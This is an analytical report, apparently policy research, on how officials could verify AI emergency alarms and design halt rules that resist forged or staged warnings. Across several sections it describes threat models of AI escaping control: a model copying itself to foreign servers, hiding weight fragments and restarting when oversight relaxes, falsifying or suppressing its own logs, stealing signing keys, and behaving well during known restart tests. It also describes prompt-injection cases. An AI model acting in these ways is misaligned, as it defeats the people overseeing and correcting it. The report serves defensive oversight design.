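All of this assumes that real and fake alarms produce different evidence. If a forger reproduces exactly what a real emergency would produce, every piece of evidence is equally likely in both cases. The ratio in Wald's test is then one, its logarithm is zero, and the total never changes, so checking for longer doesn't help the official tell whether the alarm is real.

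Most forgeries are imperfect, but a better one can greatly slow the test. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who sees all earlier evidence before choosing how to generate the next piece. Each of the two explanations allows a range of patterns. Modak and colleagues found that the speed of the best test depends on the two patterns, one from each range, that are hardest to tell apart.

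Their result assumes that the two ranges don't overlap. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) similarly assumes that some difference remains after the adversary has tampered with the evidence. Without such a difference, no test could reliably find the truth.

Suppose a better forgery cuts the rate of evidence in the invented example from 0.5 to 0.05 nats an hour. Reducing false halts tenfold would then take 46 hours of checking instead of 4.6, and four hours would screen out only 18% of the fakes. If half of real emergencies still become irreversible within three days, even the first hour of checking does more harm than it prevents. The official should either halt at once or look for a different kind of evidence.

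In the hypothetical case, she could ask her source for a longer extract from the log, but a forger who had written one convincing page could probably write more. Records held by the foreign company whose servers supposedly received the model would be more useful, because the forger may not control them.

The same is true of a staged sign, because more transcripts would show what the agent did but not who provoked it.

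### How much do the assumptions matter?

The table changes one assumption of the invented example at a time. The further check cuts the share of fakes that pass from 50% to 10%, and the last column shows the highest chance of irreversible harm at which that check is still worthwhile.

| Invented assumption | Chance that an accepted alarm is real | Halting threshold | Should the official halt without the further check? | The further check pays while the chance of irreversible harm is below |
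|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7% | 1% | Yes | 10.5% |
| One real emergency every five years | 42% | 1% | Yes | 1% |
| One real emergency every 500 years | 0.7% | 1% | No | 67% |
| One fake every 20 years | 35% | 1% | Yes | 1% |
| A halt prevents the loss half the time | 7% | 2% | Yes | 21% |
| A halt prevents the loss one time in ten | 7% | 10% | No | 58% |
| A halt costs $100 billion | 7% | 10% | No | 58% |

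Nobody knows how often real AI emergencies will happen, but deciding whether to obey the alarm doesn't require a precise estimate. Obeying is worthwhile unless real emergencies happen less often than about once every 360 years. The value of the further check depends much more on this rate. With a real emergency every five years, the check is worthwhile only if it is almost certain to finish in time.

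An attacker can also exploit uncertainty about the size of the loss. If the official believes that an emergency would cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the halting threshold falls from 1% to 0.01%. A forger can describe a larger catastrophe as easily as a smaller one, so the official shouldn't take the size of the loss from the alarm itself. She also has to ask whether the larger catastrophe is less likely, and how likely it is that someone would invent it.

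A halt may also fail to prevent the loss. If a model has already copied itself to servers abroad, switching off the developer's copies might achieve little. In the invented example, halting on an accepted alarm is worthwhile only if it prevents the loss at least 15% of the time. Below that rate, officials should check further first, because the result can make them confident enough that the emergency is real to justify a halt.

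The same is true if a halt is very expensive, for instance because it causes deaths in hospitals or leaves computer networks undefended. A halt that costs $100 billion is at first expected to cost more than it saves, but it becomes worthwhile if the alarm passes a further check. Opponents of fast shutdowns therefore have a stronger case where many essential services depend on one model and have no fallback.

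An average cost can also understate the damage from a fake alarm timed for a crisis. Suppose each halt the attacker causes costs $50 billion and every other halt still costs $10 billion. The halting threshold rises to about 4.6%, so obeying the alarm is still worthwhile, but only narrowly. The further check now saves $10 billion a year and is worthwhile if the chance of irreversible harm is below about 53%.

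### An attacker who adapts to the rule

The estimates so far are for an attacker who sends fakes at the same rate however officials respond, but a real attacker might react to the new check. If only 10% of his fakes passed, he would have to send 2.5 a year, instead of 0.5, to cause as many false halts as before. This would cost him more and give investigators five times as many chances to catch him. He might give up, in which case the check would save more than $2 billion a year.

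The attacker might also improve his fakes until half of them passed the check again. The country would then lose the savings, but the check would still delay every real halt. Officials therefore have to judge a check by how well it works after attackers have learned about it.

In this example, an attacker who wanted officials to ignore real alarms would need to send about four fakes a year. At that rate, if the official used only the first check, the chance that an accepted alarm is real would fall just below 1%, and she should stop obeying alarms. Adding the further check would raise that chance to about 4%, so she could start halting again.

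Research on quickest change detection addresses the related problem of how to detect quickly that a stream of measurements has stopped being normal, without raising too many false alarms. The standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total like Wald's but never lets it fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the response to a sudden change.

Normally, the average delay in detecting a real change grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If evidence of the change accumulates at 0.5 nats an hour, a detector that raises one false alarm a year would take roughly 18 hours to respond to it. A detector that raises one a decade would take about 23 hours.

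Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) proved in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an adversary who knows this limit on false alarms can delay detection for much longer, by making the change so slight that the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. If officials demanded a tenth as many false alarms, they might have to wait ten times as long to notice a real emergency, instead of a few hours more.

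This adversary hides a real change instead of faking one to induce a shutdown. But officials who fear fakes could demand very few false alarms, which would help him. To stay hidden, he must change less at a time, so the harm in each hour may be smaller. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure both how long he stays hidden and the total damage he does before detection.

Fake measurements can cause similar delays. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) considers several sensors that send measurements to a control centre, which adds them together. An attacker who controls one sensor can set off false alarms by sending a steadily rising signal. The centre can prevent these alarms by raising its threshold, but it then takes longer to detect a real change.

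With three sensors, their formulas imply that the worst-case delay is at least three-sevenths of the average time between false alarms. If officials wanted to average no more than one false alarm a year, they might take five months to notice a real emergency.

Bayraktar and Lai found a simple remedy in which each sensor runs its own test and the centre acts only when a second sensor raises an alarm. A single attacker can no longer set off the system, and the delay again grows only with the logarithm. This is a k-of-n rule, which allows a halt only when enough separate sources agree.

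The remedy works against more attackers if the centre waits for more alarms, provided the attackers control fewer than half of the sensors. If they controlled more than half, they could prevent any alarm by keeping those sensors silent.

Later work assumes an even better-informed attacker. In *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019), the attacker can tailor false reports to the detection rule, which must perform well against the worst attack. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) finds an attack and a defence that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

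To use such a rule, officials would first have to decide how many of their sources an attacker might control. The rules in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016), for example, require the user to set an upper limit in advance. If an attacker controlled more sources than that, agreement among those sources could make a fake alarm look confirmed.

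## How many independent confirmations should a halt need?

Officials who can't fully trust any one source can use a k-of-n rule, which allows a halt only when at least k of n sources agree. Industrial shutdown systems use the same kind of rule, because one faulty sensor could otherwise stop a plant.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipe with three pressure sensors. The system closes the shutdown valves only when at least two of them detect that the pressure has reached 48 bar. One sensor that wrongly reads high can't stop the flow, and one broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown.

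The international standard for these systems requires designers to set a maximum rate of false shutdowns. Ye notes that false shutdowns can also make a plant less safe, because operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, and people make mistakes when they restart the plant.

### How the votes add up

In an AI emergency, the votes would come from confirmation channels, which are sources of evidence that can support or refute an alarm without relying on whoever raised it. Suppose that each channel wrongly supports a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real emergency 1% of the time, and that the channels err independently. These percentages are invented for illustration.

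If either of two channels is enough for a halt, a false alarm causes one unless both channels reject it. Officials miss a real emergency only if both channels miss it:

*false halts = 1 − 0.9² = 19%*

*missed emergencies = 0.01² = 0.01%*

If both channels must agree, false halts fall to 0.1², or 1%, but missed emergencies rise to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* describes the same drawback in shutdown circuits, where requiring two contacts to operate doubles the risk that the circuit fails when needed.

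With two of three, the figures are:

*false halts = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%*

*missed emergencies = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%*

Requiring two of three channels to agree makes both missed emergencies and false shutdowns much less likely than relying on a single channel. But PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, reports that in industrial systems two-of-three is no better than one-of-two at catching real emergencies, and no better than two-of-two at avoiding false shutdowns.

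### When three sources are really one

Three reviewers who read the same forged log count as one channel. If the log fools one of them, it will probably fool the others, so adding reviewers keeps the chance of a false halt close to 10%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For a two-of-three system, Ye's formula is:

*false shutdowns per hour = 6 × (1 − β)² × λ² × T + β × λ*

Here λ is the number of false signals per hour from one sensor, T is the average repair time in hours, and β is the share of false signals that affect all the sensors at once. The first term covers two sensors that fail separately, and the second covers shared failures.

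Suppose a system shuts down when two of its three sensors signal danger. Each sensor gives one false signal every 100,000 hours, repairs take 100 hours, and 5% of false signals appear on all three sensors at once. These shared failures then cause about nine times as many false shutdowns as separate failures that happen to overlap. Requiring all three sensors to agree would nearly eliminate false shutdowns from separate failures but wouldn't reduce those from shared ones.

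An attacker tries to make all the sources give the same false signal by forging something they will all read. Officials therefore have to count the separate origins of the evidence rather than the people who vouch for it. The six companies that officials cited in June would have provided strong confirmation if each had discovered Fable 5's flaw in its own tests, but five of them would have added very little if they had relied on Amazon's report.

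### Allowing for an attacker

Suppose an attacker controls *b* of the *n* channels and can make them either confirm a false alarm or stay silent in a real emergency. Suppose also that another *m* channels, which the attacker does not control, miss the emergency.

To stop the attacker from causing a halt alone, officials must require more votes than he controls:

*k ≥ b + 1*

In a real emergency, he silences his *b* channels and another *m* fail honestly. The remaining channels must still be enough for a halt:

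*n − b − m ≥ k*

Together, these conditions give:

*n ≥ 2b + m + 1*

To tolerate one compromised channel and one honest channel that fails, officials need four channels, with two votes required for a halt. Fellouris and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for sensor networks. They assume an attacker who knows when the real change begins and sees all the honest sensors' data.

Officials need the fourth channel only because an attacker might hide a real emergency. An attacker who only wanted to cause a halt would have no reason to silence any channel, so two of three channels would be enough. But a developer might suppress evidence that its model had escaped, and so might a model with access to its own logs. Officials who don't know which kind of attacker they face need all four channels.

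The condition has a gap, because honest channels can also support a false alarm by mistake. If the attacker fakes one of four channels, he needs only one of the other three to err:

*1 − 0.9³ = 27%*

Three independent attempts would give him a 61% chance of at least one halt. Fellouris and colleagues found the same weakness in their rules. If a rule requires only one more alarm than there are compromised sensors, a single false alarm from an uncompromised sensor is enough to meet the requirement. Their sensors have adjustable thresholds, so a designer can make such errors very rare, but a company searching its records or a laboratory testing a model may have no threshold to adjust.

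Officials need one more vote and one more channel to tolerate one honest false confirmation as well, so the rule requires votes from three of five channels. The table uses the same invented error rates.

| Rule | False halts without an attacker | Missed emergencies without an attacker | False halts if he fakes one channel | Missed emergencies if he silences one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
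| One of two | 19% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of two | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 2% |
| Two of four | 5.2% | 0.0004% | 27% | 0.03% |
| Three of four | 0.4% | 0.06% | 2.8% | 3% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.001% | 5.2% | 0.06% |

Requiring three of four channels to confirm gives the best protection against a fake warning, but it misses 3% of real emergencies if the attacker silences one channel. Officials who worry mainly about induced shutdowns might accept that miss rate, while those who fear a hidden escape probably wouldn't.

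Fellouris and colleagues reject any rule that adds up only the strongest signals, because one compromised sensor could then cause a false alarm by itself. An official would follow such a rule if she let one shocking recording outweigh three sources that found nothing.

Another rule divides the sensors into 2b + 1 groups. Each group pools its evidence and casts one vote, and the system acts when b + 1 groups agree. The rule uses groups to detect changes faster, but they would also suit sources that depend on each other. Ten analysts who read the same log could form one group, which could find flaws in the log sooner but would cast only one vote.

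### How long do confirmations take?

Suppose four channels take half an hour, two hours, 12 hours and 48 hours to report, and all of them confirm a real emergency. Officials can halt after half an hour if they need one confirmation, after two hours if they need two, and after 12 hours if they need three.

These times get much longer if some channels fail. Under a two-of-four rule, an attacker who silences the fastest channel delays the halt from two hours to 12. If the next fastest channel also misses the emergency, officials have to wait 48 hours. The rule still allows a halt after both failures, but by then 37% of real emergencies would have become irreversible, assuming as in the earlier example that half do so within three days.

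Requiring more confirmations lets officials dismiss false alarms sooner. They can close an alarm once too few channels remain to reach k votes, which takes *n − k + 1* refusals. If all four channels reject a fake, officials can clear it in 48 hours under a one-of-four rule, 12 hours under two-of-four, and two hours under three-of-four. An attacker can prolong the uncertainty by faking a single confirmation. If the attacker fakes the fastest channel under a two-of-four rule, the other three must all reject the alarm, so it stays open for 48 hours even though it never causes a halt.

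Officials also need to decide how to count a channel that doesn't respond. Ye notes that some industrial systems shut down when a sensor detects a fault in itself, so a broken sensor in effect counts as a vote for a shutdown. If officials treated silent channels the same way, an attacker could add a vote for a halt by knocking a source offline, which may be easier than faking its evidence. If they counted silence as a vote against a halt, the attacker could knock sources offline to hide a real emergency.

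### Which channels would an AI incident offer?

Five kinds of evidence could help officials check an alarm, but some of them depend on each other.

| Channel | Who holds it? | What could it show? | What might it share with other channels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The developer, and companies that build products on the model | What the model read, wrote and did | Evaluators often rely on them |
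| Cloud and network records | Cloud companies, network operators and other online services | Whether the alleged connections and transfers took place | The developer may own the cloud service, or the cloud company may have raised the alarm |
| Victim's forensic evidence | The organisation that was attacked | What happened on its systems | It may include logs from outside services |
| Replay | An outside evaluator | Whether the model can behave as alleged | It needs the developer's model and usually its logs |
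| Intelligence on the suspected attacker | Intelligence agencies | Whether someone planned a fake | It may come from the person who raised the alarm |

The developer's logs usually contain the most detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping every input and output, including web pages the model read, its written reasoning, and records from the software that connects it to its tools. But in 2025, Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, though it could keep them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data stored. If a forged report described an incident from two months earlier, or one involving such a customer, the developer might have no records to refute it.

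Cloud and network records could fill some of these gaps. If a model had copied itself to servers abroad, the servers' owner should have a record of a very large transfer. But when the cloud company raised the alarm, as Amazon did with Fable 5, its records can't count as independent confirmation.

A victim's evidence doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, but the victim may need AI to analyse it. The Record reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse its records of the July attack with leading AI models, their safety filters blocked the work. Hugging Face says, in an account quoted by Schneier, that it instead used openly available models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the agents' encrypted code. A victim that relied on the suspected company's model would lose some of its independence, and could lose access to the model if officials halted it.

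Outside evaluators can be less independent than they look. METR did not take payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the attack, but it relied on OpenAI's transcripts and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. Its investigators also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. METR's work is good evidence of how the agents behaved. But METR and OpenAI should count as one channel for confirming that OpenAI's records were genuine, even though METR checked them for gaps and tampering.

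### Why a replay may not settle the matter

An evaluator could rerun the model instead of relying on an old transcript. According to Ezell and colleagues, reconstructing an incident requires the complete inputs, the same model version and the same runtime environment. It also requires settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices.

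Even with these settings, an agent may not repeat what it did, because the web pages it reads may have changed and the contents of its tools differ from day to day. A small difference early in a task can lead it to take another action, which changes what it reads afterwards. In the Hugging Face case, evaluators would also have had to recreate the messages the agents were sending each other.

If a replay doesn't reproduce the reported misbehaviour, that is only weak evidence of a forgery. If a model misbehaves in one of every thousand runs, 300 runs have only a 26% chance of showing it. About 3,000 runs would raise that to 95%, but each run of a long task could take hours. A successful replay doesn't prove the report is genuine either, because it shows only that the model can misbehave as alleged, and a forger might have chosen that behaviour for this reason.

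A halt can also make replay harder. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 25 July the company stopped all use of the main model behind the attack and moved copies of that family of models to restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution, but an outside evaluator would then have needed an exception from OpenAI to use the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers prepare secure ways for investigators to use a model after an incident.

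A full outside investigation would be too slow for the first decision. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that narrower initial inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

### What should the channels confirm?

A k-of-n rule offers little protection against a staged sign if officials ask only whether the event happened. If an outsider's hidden instructions made an agent delete a hospital's files, the developer, the cloud company and the hospital could all truthfully confirm the deletion, giving officials three independent votes for a halt.

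Officials could instead ask whether the agent acted without an outsider's influence, but fewer channels can provide evidence of that. For example, security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues write that a rigorous diagnosis would require the email, the assistant's intermediate prompts and outputs, and its reasoning. Most of this evidence would be in the logs of the company that ran the assistant, although the victim might still have the email.

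Intelligence agencies might know who planted the instructions, but they often can't share their evidence without exposing its source. Their silence is weak evidence that there is no plot, since they fail to detect many. An agency's report that a foreign state was preparing a forgery would be a strong reason to doubt an alarm, but an agency's failure to find such a plan shouldn't count toward a halt.

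The number of usable channels is therefore often smaller than the list suggests. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside services the agents had used. Even if these three channels were fully independent, a two-of-three rule could tolerate an attacker controlling one of them only if the other two both worked.

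## Which rules for halting resist abuse without losing speed?

A k-of-n rule can keep officials from acting on a single fake, but it doesn't stop an attacker who sends the halt order himself, as people did on the Polish railways.

### Signed orders and signed evidence

A digital signature would close that gap. The agency uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of its order, and the company checks it with the matching public key in a fraction of a second. The check fails if anyone has changed a single character or used a different key. The order should also name the model and carry a date and serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a genuine order and resend it a year later.

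In June, officials phoned Anthropic more than four hours before their written order arrived. An impostor could have made the same call. Waiting for a digital signature adds little delay if the agency has its signing key at hand, but it could take hours if the only official with the key is asleep or if a runaway system has knocked the agency's network offline. Giving keys to more officials reduces that risk but creates more keys for someone to steal.

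A signed order would have changed nothing in the hypothetical case of the forged log, because the official's signature would have been valid.

Developers could also sign their logs as the model produces them. The official could then have seen within seconds that the log lacked a valid signature. But a whistleblower's photo of a screen has no signature, so an official who insisted on one would turn away some honest insiders. Signed logs also don't expose a staged warning sign, because the agent really did what they record. And a runaway model that gained access to the signing key could sign a false record of good behaviour.

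### Restricting the model during the check

An official who can't tell whether an alarm is real could restrict the model at once and decide on a full halt after the check. In the invented example used for the break-even calculations, the attacker's fakes cause 0.25 full halts a year at $10 billion each, or $2.5 billion a year. Suppose a short pause costs $0.2 billion and lasts until the further check is finished. Only 0.05 fakes a year pass that check and lead to a full halt:

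*0.25 × $0.2 billion + 0.05 × $10 billion = $0.55 billion a year*

This assumes that the pause keeps a real danger under control. In the example, ignoring real emergencies would cost $19 billion a year, so pausing first is better than an immediate full halt only if fewer than about 10% of real emergencies become irreversible during the pause. With no restrictions during a two-day check, 37% would become irreversible, so the pause would have to prevent almost three-quarters of those cases.

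Whether it could depends on the danger. O'Brien and colleagues list 16 measures short of shutdown, many more than the AI Kill Switch Act does. Four kinds of first step show how much their effects differ:

| First step | What might it contain? | What keeps working? | How could a real danger get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the number of requests per hour | A campaign run by thousands of agents | Ordinary questions, but fewer of them | A single answer could be enough, such as instructions for a weapon |
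| Cut off tools and web access | An agent that breaks into other systems | Answering questions and summarising text | The model could persuade a person to act for it |
| Isolate one agent or account | A single hijacked agent | Service to all other customers | Other copies could have the same flaw |
| Return to an earlier model | A fault in the newest version | Most tasks, perhaps less well | The earlier model could have the same fault |

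O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its limit on requests per hour. Users then build agents on its model, and journalists discover that some of the agents are trying to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

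Exempting hospitals and emergency services greatly reduces the harm from a false alarm, but attackers can also use the exemption to get around the restriction. In one scenario, attackers get past a model's filters and obtain instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers leaving the model on for approved customers, but shuts it down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

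Tools for smaller interventions already exist. Axios describes a product from the software company Salesforce that can stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop still takes effect even if the agent tries to evade it.

A forger who knows that officials will start with a limited step can invent a danger that the step wouldn't contain. His log might show the model disabling the filter that officials would rely on. Officials should then demand evidence that the filter was disabled before ordering a full halt. The limited step might also be enough for a forger who only wants a pause.

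Gruetzemacher suggests a stricter rule for measures that disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials would use them only after an incident had done roughly as much damage as the measure would do. A forged log would fail this test because it comes with no damage, but so would a genuine report that a model had copied itself abroad and not yet acted.

### Limits on how often officials can halt a model

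A cheap pause is worth ordering on very weak evidence. The reasoning that gave a 1% threshold for a full halt also justifies a pause that costs $0.2 billion and contains the danger whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.02%. Many anonymous tips might meet that threshold. An attacker could then do as much damage as he did with full halts by causing about one pause a month, and he could use much cruder fakes.

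Lawmakers could cap the number of pauses or halts, but an attacker could use up the allowance with fakes and then launch a real attack. A cap would be costly even if nobody exploited it this way. In the invented example, a rule that made officials ignore all alarms for three months after one full halt would avoid about $0.65 billion in false halts but lose about $4.75 billion in real emergencies.

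Making repeated halts harder would be safer than forbidding them. A second halt within a month might need one more confirmation, or the approval of an official who had no part in the first. Officials could also apply the limit separately to each source of warnings, much as India's airport committees now consider where a threat comes from.

Caps make more sense for automatic triggers. A monitoring system might be allowed to pause a model twice a day without approval, after which a person would have to decide on any further pause. This would stop a faulty or jammed monitor from pausing the model repeatedly all day. A runaway model could exploit the rule by setting off two harmless alarms and then acting while the system waited for a person, so somebody would have to be on duty at all times.

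### Penalties for false reports

A fine or prison sentence might deter an employee or a commercial rival from faking an alarm, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer whom the police can't reach.

Penalties could also discourage honest people from raising alarms. In the invented example, a penalty that deterred every fake would save $2.5 billion a year, but it would do more harm than good if it also prevented more than about 13% of real alarms. If officials already used a short pause, fakes would cost only $0.55 billion a year, and that threshold would fall to about 3%.

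Rules meant to protect sensitive information can also make employees afraid to speak, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In October 2026, the company fired three employees for what it called violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside safety evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dismissals might hesitate to report a real danger.

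A narrower law could punish only people who knew their evidence was false, and let informants give their names to investigators confidentially. It would deter fewer fakes than a broader law, because prosecutors would often struggle to prove what someone knew. But an honest employee who misread a log would have less to fear.

### Halts that expire

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order. If every order lapsed after 72 hours unless officials renewed it, the model in the hypothetical case would have returned on Monday night, but it stayed off for nine days after the engineers exposed the forgery. An expiry date doesn't slow the first response.

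But a real threat could wait for the order to lapse. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that splits its weights into pieces, hides them on many people's devices, and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests officials are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the AI, which has learned from its failed escape.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of emergency. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, an automatic breaker can separate them and reset quickly. If an AI is deliberately fighting its operators, officials should keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone. Halts that expire automatically suit the first kind much better than the second. An attacker who wanted a long halt would therefore fake the second kind, and officials might not know in the first hours which kind they faced.

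Gruetzemacher's framework includes no category for a person who fakes either kind. He leaves detection and verification to other researchers, and argues that the response should still work when both are working badly. That is sensible for an emergency that moves faster than people can investigate, but a fake is also most likely to succeed when detection and verification are working badly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* doesn't discuss false alarms, honest or deliberate, although it suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a last resort.

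When a halt order expires, officials should have to decide whether to renew it, and full service should not resume automatically. If they have learned nothing new after 72 hours, an alarm that had a 7% chance of being real still has that chance, and they should probably renew the order. The rule could require a different official to approve each renewal and publish the reasons. Cautious officials might keep renewing a doubtful order to avoid blame, but each would have to defend the decision publicly.

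Officials could also let the model return in a limited form. Gruetzemacher recommends that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until responders confirm that the threat is gone. A model might answer questions for hospitals, for example, but have no access to tools. This would limit the harm from a false alarm, although it wouldn't stop a copy already hidden elsewhere.

### Saving the evidence and practising the restart

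A halt can destroy the evidence needed to lift it. Cutting the power erases a computer's working memory, and O'Brien and colleagues list some measures that involve destroying a model and its data. If officials destroyed a model because of a forged log, its developer could no longer test it to show that it was safe. A halt order should therefore require the company to save the model, its settings and its logs, and to disconnect the system from the network before cutting the power wherever that is safe.

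Copying everything before stopping the model could take hours, so in a fast emergency the company should skip this step and make do with the records it already has. The company can avoid much of this delay by continuously sending records to an outside archive that doesn't allow changes. A runaway model could then falsify new records but not old ones. The saved copy of the model is also a risk, because a thief could run it.

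Practising the restart can shorten halts without slowing the response at the start of an emergency. Suppose each full halt in the invented example lasts ten days and costs $1 billion a day. If rehearsals cut that to four days, the annual cost of fakes would fall from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, even if they caused just as many halts. In a rehearsal, the company and the regulator would switch a service off, bring it back and measure how long each step took. They might find causes of delay, such as nobody knowing who could approve the restart.

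They should also agree in advance on what the company has to prove. If a report said that a model had copied itself to a certain server, showing that the transfer never took place might be enough. The testers wouldn't have to prove that the model was safe in every respect, which they couldn't do.

However, a dangerous model could recognise a fixed restart test and behave well until it was over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the reasons not to rely on a final check before release. Testers could make this harder by keeping some of the tests secret and changing them between rehearsals.

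A restart also needs protection against impostors. For power systems, Gruetzemacher suggests requiring two people to authenticate physically before anyone can switch the power back on. The same rule would make it harder for a runaway model to restart itself with a stolen password. But it could prolong a false halt if one of the two people were unreachable, so each would need a deputy.

### Chips that need a licence to run

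The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed controlling AI through the chips it runs on (CNAS, 2024). A chip would work only while it held a valid operating licence, which the issuer would have to renew. Firmware updates, which change a chip's built-in software, could add early versions of this control to chips exported to countries where buyers might divert them to someone else.

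The main advantage over an ordinary stop command is that a runaway model can't defeat the system by blocking messages. If the model kept the chip from contacting the issuer, the licence would run out and the chip would stop.

If chips need a licence to keep running, an attacker could disable the licence service and wait for the machines to stop, without having to fake an emergency. The damage could also be wider than from an order to halt one model, because a chip without a licence would stop running everything.

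Longer licences would protect against an outage but slow down a real halt. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and each chip renews it when five days remain. If the renewal service failed, the first chips would stop after five days and the last after 30, so a four-day outage would do no harm. But officials who halted a dangerous model by refusing to renew its chips' licences would face the same delay. If licences lasted one day and chips renewed them an hour before they ran out, officials could stop every chip within a day, but so could an attacker who kept the service offline for that long.

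Officials could add a direct stop order for emergencies, although a model that controlled the data centre's network might block it. They could also divide the licence service among three issuers and let a chip run if any two approved. An attacker would then have to disable two issuers to stop the chips, and a runaway model would have to steal two issuers' keys to keep them running.

None of this is ready for large-scale use. CNAS says the chips would need further investment in hardware and software security, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its lowest rating for technological readiness to controls built into chips. A dangerous model could also run on chips without such controls, so every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

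### Evaluators inside AI companies

The official in the hypothetical case could ask only the accused company. Outside evaluators already working there could have searched its records that night. In the invented example, waiting two days before every halt would cost $7 billion a year because some emergencies would become irreversible. If embedded evaluators could finish the further check in six hours, the delay would cost about $1.1 billion, less than the $2 billion the check saves.

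Two companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had given METR the same access as its own employees. Some security professionals welcomed this in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people couldn't audit a leading AI company, because he thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His objection is strongest for a general audit. Six people who know where the records are would be much better able to answer a single question, such as whether a particular transfer took place on Friday.

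OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

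That limit matters in an emergency because evaluators who had to request permission to see a log would lose much of their speed advantage. The right to publish also matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. A company with that power could withhold a finding that confirmed an alarm, so officials would have reason to doubt a reassuring report.

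Apollo Research's team will look for signs that models are undermining the controls on themselves or their successors. Answering a regulator's urgent question about a leaked log would be a different job. Companies and governments would have to agree on who may ask, how quickly the evaluators must reply and what they may reveal.

Evaluators could also help by finding weaknesses before an alarm is raised. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have fixes. But an attacker who took over an evaluator's account could send officials a false warning that looked unusually credible. Officials should call the evaluator on a number they already have before treating a warning from its account as confirmation.

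### The US-China incident channel

Checking whether a model has copied itself abroad may require help from another country. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, both of which confirm the agreement but give no details of how the channel would work.

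EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the United States and China were still developing the channel on 12 November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the important questions were what counted as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a week later. The US Treasury Secretary then announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. There appears to be no public confirmation that the incident channel was working by the end of November.

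A working channel could be very useful against a forgery. If the log in the hypothetical case had named a server in China, the American official could have asked Chinese officials whether the server existed and had received a large transfer. The channel could also help with disguised signs. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in one country, it is unclear how the other government could show that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

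But the other government might lie. It could deny a real transfer to protect a model it had stolen, or confirm one that never happened to get a competitor's model shut down. Its answer would be more useful if it included records that American investigators could compare with their own, such as the exact time and size of a transfer. The channel would also give a hostile government a way to deliver a false warning. American officials should treat any warning sent through it as one source's claim, even if it has a valid signature.
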